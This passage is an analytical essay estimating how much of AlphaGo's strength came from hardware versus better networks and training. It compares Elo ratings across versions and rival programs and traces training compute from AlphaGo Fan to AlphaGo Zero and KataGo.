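This is a rough estimate. Some of the 40 to 95 points per doubling may have come from the larger clusters' extra CPUs and search threads, and the returns were shrinking, which favours the lower end of the range. But a TPU also shortened the wait for each answer, which adding more GPUs would not have done. By the calculation above, it could run a batch of eight positions in about half a millisecond, not counting communication with the host, while the old GPUs took 4.8 milliseconds for a single position.

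The chips arguably deserve some credit for the larger networks too, because the wider layers would have cut AlphaGo's evaluations by nearly half on the 2015 GPUs. Counting the full sevenfold increase in computing capacity raises the estimate to between 110 and 265 points.

Even if the TPUs evaluated 13 times as many positions as the GPUs had, the same rates would give a gain of 150 to 350 points. At least 240 of the 595 points would have to come from something else, most likely the better-trained networks. DeepMind could have tested this directly by running AlphaGo Lee's networks on the old GPUs, or AlphaGo Fan's on TPUs, but its 2017 tournament included neither combination.

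## What the cluster says about computing power in game AI

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Miles Brundage, who studies how to measure and forecast AI progress, questioned how much of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui came from better algorithms. He had looked briefly into the hardware behind other Go programs and found none that used more than about 36 CPUs, while AlphaGo's largest version had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. He thought AlphaGo would probably still beat the other programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the published ratings suggested. He also thought a fair assessment had to allow for DeepMind's large set of training games and its team of 15 to 20 people.

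### AlphaGo against its rivals

DeepMind's own tournament provides a test of this argument:

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Limit per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 5 seconds | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 5 seconds | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | none | 5 seconds | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | none | 5 seconds | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 | none | 400,000 simulations | 1,298 |
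| Fuego | 16 | none | 100,000 simulations | 1,148 |
| GnuGo | 1 | none | level 10 | 431 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 1,211 Elo points above Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program. The single-machine version was already 961 points ahead, and the cluster added the other 250, about a fifth of the lead. The single-machine version won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, and 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone started with four handicap stones.

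The single-machine version of AlphaGo also used more hardware than its rivals, so its results against them don't settle how much computing power mattered. Silver and colleagues ran every program except distributed AlphaGo on machines with the same specification, using the best configuration each program supported. But the rivals didn't use the GPUs, and most used far fewer CPUs.

Brundage's best evidence is the version of AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and one GPU, which was rated 2,181. He called this only slightly higher than Crazy Stone and Zen, but it is 252 points above Crazy Stone, which is more than one amateur dan rank and implies an 81% win rate. AlphaGo also had 2 seconds per move, while Crazy Stone had 5. The comparison is rough because the one-GPU version played only other versions of AlphaGo.

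Brundage also pointed out, correctly, that hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, but most of the improvement required very little hardware. Adding seven GPUs to the same computer gained 709 of the 987 points between the one-GPU version and the largest cluster.

Extra CPUs don't explain AlphaGo's lead either. With rollouts but no neural networks, AlphaGo rated 1,457 on 48 CPUs, and it won only 5% of its games against Crazy Stone on 32. Adding the policy network raised the rating to 2,416, and adding the value network as well raised it to 2,890. The policy network could even play without any search, by picking the move it considered most likely. In that form it won 55% of its games against Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations for each move. (Brundage wrote that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed all existing programs. The version that did so had no rollouts,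 but it still searched.)

Running Crazy Stone on DeepMind's cluster would have increased its CPU count from 32 to 1,202, a little over five doublings. If each doubling had added 100 rating points, Crazy Stone would have reached about 2,450, still 440 points below AlphaGo on a single machine. An estimate of 100 points is probably generous, since AlphaGo gained only about 56 per doubling when it moved to the cluster.

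A fairer opponent would have been another program with neural networks. Brundage suggested Facebook's darkfmcts3, whose largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo. It ranked 5 dan on the KGS Go server, where Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan. This suggests that a large number of GPUs was not enough by itself, although it is unclear how many darkfmcts3 used on the server. A new version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. DeepMind's tournament included neither darkfmcts3 nor this version of Zen, so nobody knows how far ahead AlphaGo was of the best neural-network programs on the same chips.

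AlphaGo's win surprised many people. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade. Hiroshi Yamashita came closer in 2011, when he extended the trend in program strength and projected superhuman Go in four years. Brundage argued that small teams with modest computers had produced such trends, so a jump was to be expected once a large company made a serious attempt. The tournament supports his general point, but the cluster was a small part of that attempt. On one machine, AlphaGo was already four amateur ranks above Crazy Stone and about level with Fan Hui.

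### The comparison with Deep Blue

AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. Silver and colleagues credited the policy network with choosing positions more intelligently and the value network with judging them more precisely. Deep Blue relied on a handwritten evaluation function.

AlphaGo examined fewer positions per second than Deep Blue because it did far more computation on each one. The match version's policy network had about 3.9 million weights and applied nearly all of them at each of the board's 361 points, or roughly 2.8 billion operations per position. At the calculated ceiling of 37,000 positions a second, the 176 GPUs would have performed about 100 trillion operations a second. Deep Blue, at the 100 million positions a second in Okun's report, would have had to perform a million operations on each position to match that total. A handwritten chess evaluation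 needs far fewer.

### Training took more computing than the match

DeepMind trained the networks on fewer GPUs than the match used, but for much longer:

| Training stage | GPUs | Time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, from human games | 50 | about 3 weeks | 1,050 |
| Policy network, from self-play | 50 | 1 day | 50 |
| Value network | 50 | 1 week | 350 |
| Total | | | 1,450 |

If each formal game against Fan Hui lasted about two hours, with AlphaGo searching throughout, the five games used about 73 GPU-days on the 176 GPUs. By that estimate, training took about 20 times as much GPU time as the match.

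The real ratio was higher, because the table leaves out the 30 million self-play games that DeepMind generated to train the value network. In the one-day stage, 50 GPUs played 1.28 million games, or 25,600 per GPU-day. At that rate, 30 million games would take about 1,200 GPU-days. This is probably too high, since the GPUs also updated the policy network during that stage, but the missing games could have taken nearly as much computing as everything in the table. The table also omits a second pass through the training pipeline, which Silver and colleagues mention.

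### Where AlphaGo stands in the compute data

Researchers who study trends in AI computing usually count the floating-point operations (FLOP) in a model's training and ignore the hardware that later runs it. The research institute Epoch AI keeps the main database of these figures. According to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, some figures come from developers. Epoch AI estimates others by counting operations, multiplying training time by hardware speed, or working from costs or benchmark results.

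Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, traced the growth of training compute since 1952 across 123 notable systems. They date the start of a "Large-Scale Era" to AlphaGo in late 2015, when companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much computation as the existing trend implied.

The published training details are enough for a rough count of AlphaGo Fan's operations. The policy network trained on 340 million batches of 16 positions, and the value network on 50 million batches of 32. Evaluating each position took about 2.8 billion operations, and training on it took roughly three times as many. Together, that is about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. At 200 moves a game, the self-play games would add about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, for a total close to 10<sup>20</sup>.

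The hardware method gives a similar answer. A GPU that evaluates a position in 4.8 milliseconds performs about 580 billion operations a second, and 1,450 GPU-days at that speed is 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The GPUs could process positions in batches during training, which may have made them several times faster, so the hardware estimate could be too low.

Sevilla and colleagues allow for a factor-of-two error in either direction on each estimate, because two methods applied to the same system differed by about that much. The margin should probably be wider for AlphaGo Fan, given the second training pass. The estimates cover only the final training run of each system, excluding failed experiments and earlier versions.

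Sevilla and colleagues' trend for 2010 to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. A total of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would put AlphaGo Fan about 30 times above it, in line with their description. Their separate trend for large-scale models starts at 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in September 2015, about 40 times this estimate, but that figure is the start of a line fitted through 16 models, not a measurement of AlphaGo. They first chose the large-scale models by eye and set the numerical cutoff afterwards, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Training AlphaGo Fan took an unusual amount of computation for its time, but what DeepMind did next is stronger evidence of a new era.

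### From searching in matches to searching in training

AlphaGo's later versions became much stronger while using fewer chips to play, as the 2017 tournament by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues showed:

| Version | Chips used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
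| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | not given | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each ran on a single machine. Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, and Zero learned entirely by playing itself.

In the last row, AlphaGo Zero's network, which chose each move after evaluating the board once, was rated only 89 Elo points below the full 2015 system. One evaluation takes about 34 billion operations, since the network has about 80 layers of 256 filters. In 5 seconds, the 176 GPUs could have performed up to 15,000 times as many operations.

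Better network designs account for much of the improvement. In a test on a fixed set of training games, replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Each change added more than twice as many points as the 2015 cluster did.

The other source of improvement was a huge increase in training. For each move in a training game, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations, and the network then learned to predict which move the search would favour. The network's initial assessment of a position therefore reflected many earlier searches, and AlphaGo Zero needed less search during a match.

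DeepMind first trained AlphaGo Zero for three days, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds per move. With 200 moves to a game, the number of searches running at any moment would have been about

$$\frac{4{,}900{,}000 \times 200 \times 0.4\text{ seconds}}{259{,}200\text{ seconds}} \approx 1{,}500$$

If games averaged 150 moves, about 1,100 searches would have been running at once. If each search had its own machine with 4 TPUs, as in the matches, the games would have used between 4,500 and 6,000 TPUs. The paper doesn't give the number, but the estimate is plausible because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games for AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi. Updating AlphaGo Zero's network took only 64 GPUs, compared with 50 in 2015, so nearly all the extra computing went into playing games.

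The version that rated 5,185 used a network twice as deep and a longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games. Its games alone required about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, at 200 moves a game, 1,600 simulations a move and 34 billion operations a simulation. That is roughly 3,000 times the estimate for AlphaGo Fan. This fits Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, which lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model.

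No other model came close to that scale until language models did in 2020. The database has no game-playing models of that scale after 2017. Alex Lyzhov found, in an analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite, that even GPT-3, which took the most computation to train of any 2020 model, took only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

### Cheaper training

Later programs showed that self-play training could require much less computation. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, trained on 2,000 GPUs for nine days. In 2019 the trading firm Jane Street trained its own program, KataGo, for 19 days on at most 28 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo reached ELF OpenGo's strength with about one-fiftieth of the computation. Bug fixes and small optimizations also helped the 19-day run surpass the strength of KataGo's earlier one-week run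 in little more than three days, on slightly less hardware.

KataGo's training took at most 532 GPU-days, about a third of AlphaGo Fan's 1,450. KataGo's V100s were much faster than 2015 GPUs, so it didn't necessarily use less arithmetic, but a small team could now train a far stronger program. By 2026, one robotics researcher, Eric Jang, could take on rebuilding AlphaGo during a sabbatical, as he told the Dwarkesh Podcast.

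The largest AI clusters are now far larger than anything DeepMind used for Go. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI brought online in Memphis in 2024, started with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, about 570 times as many as AlphaGo used against Fan Hui. xAI has since expanded it. Each H100 is also many times faster than a GPU from 2015, so the difference in computing power is even greater than the difference in GPU count.
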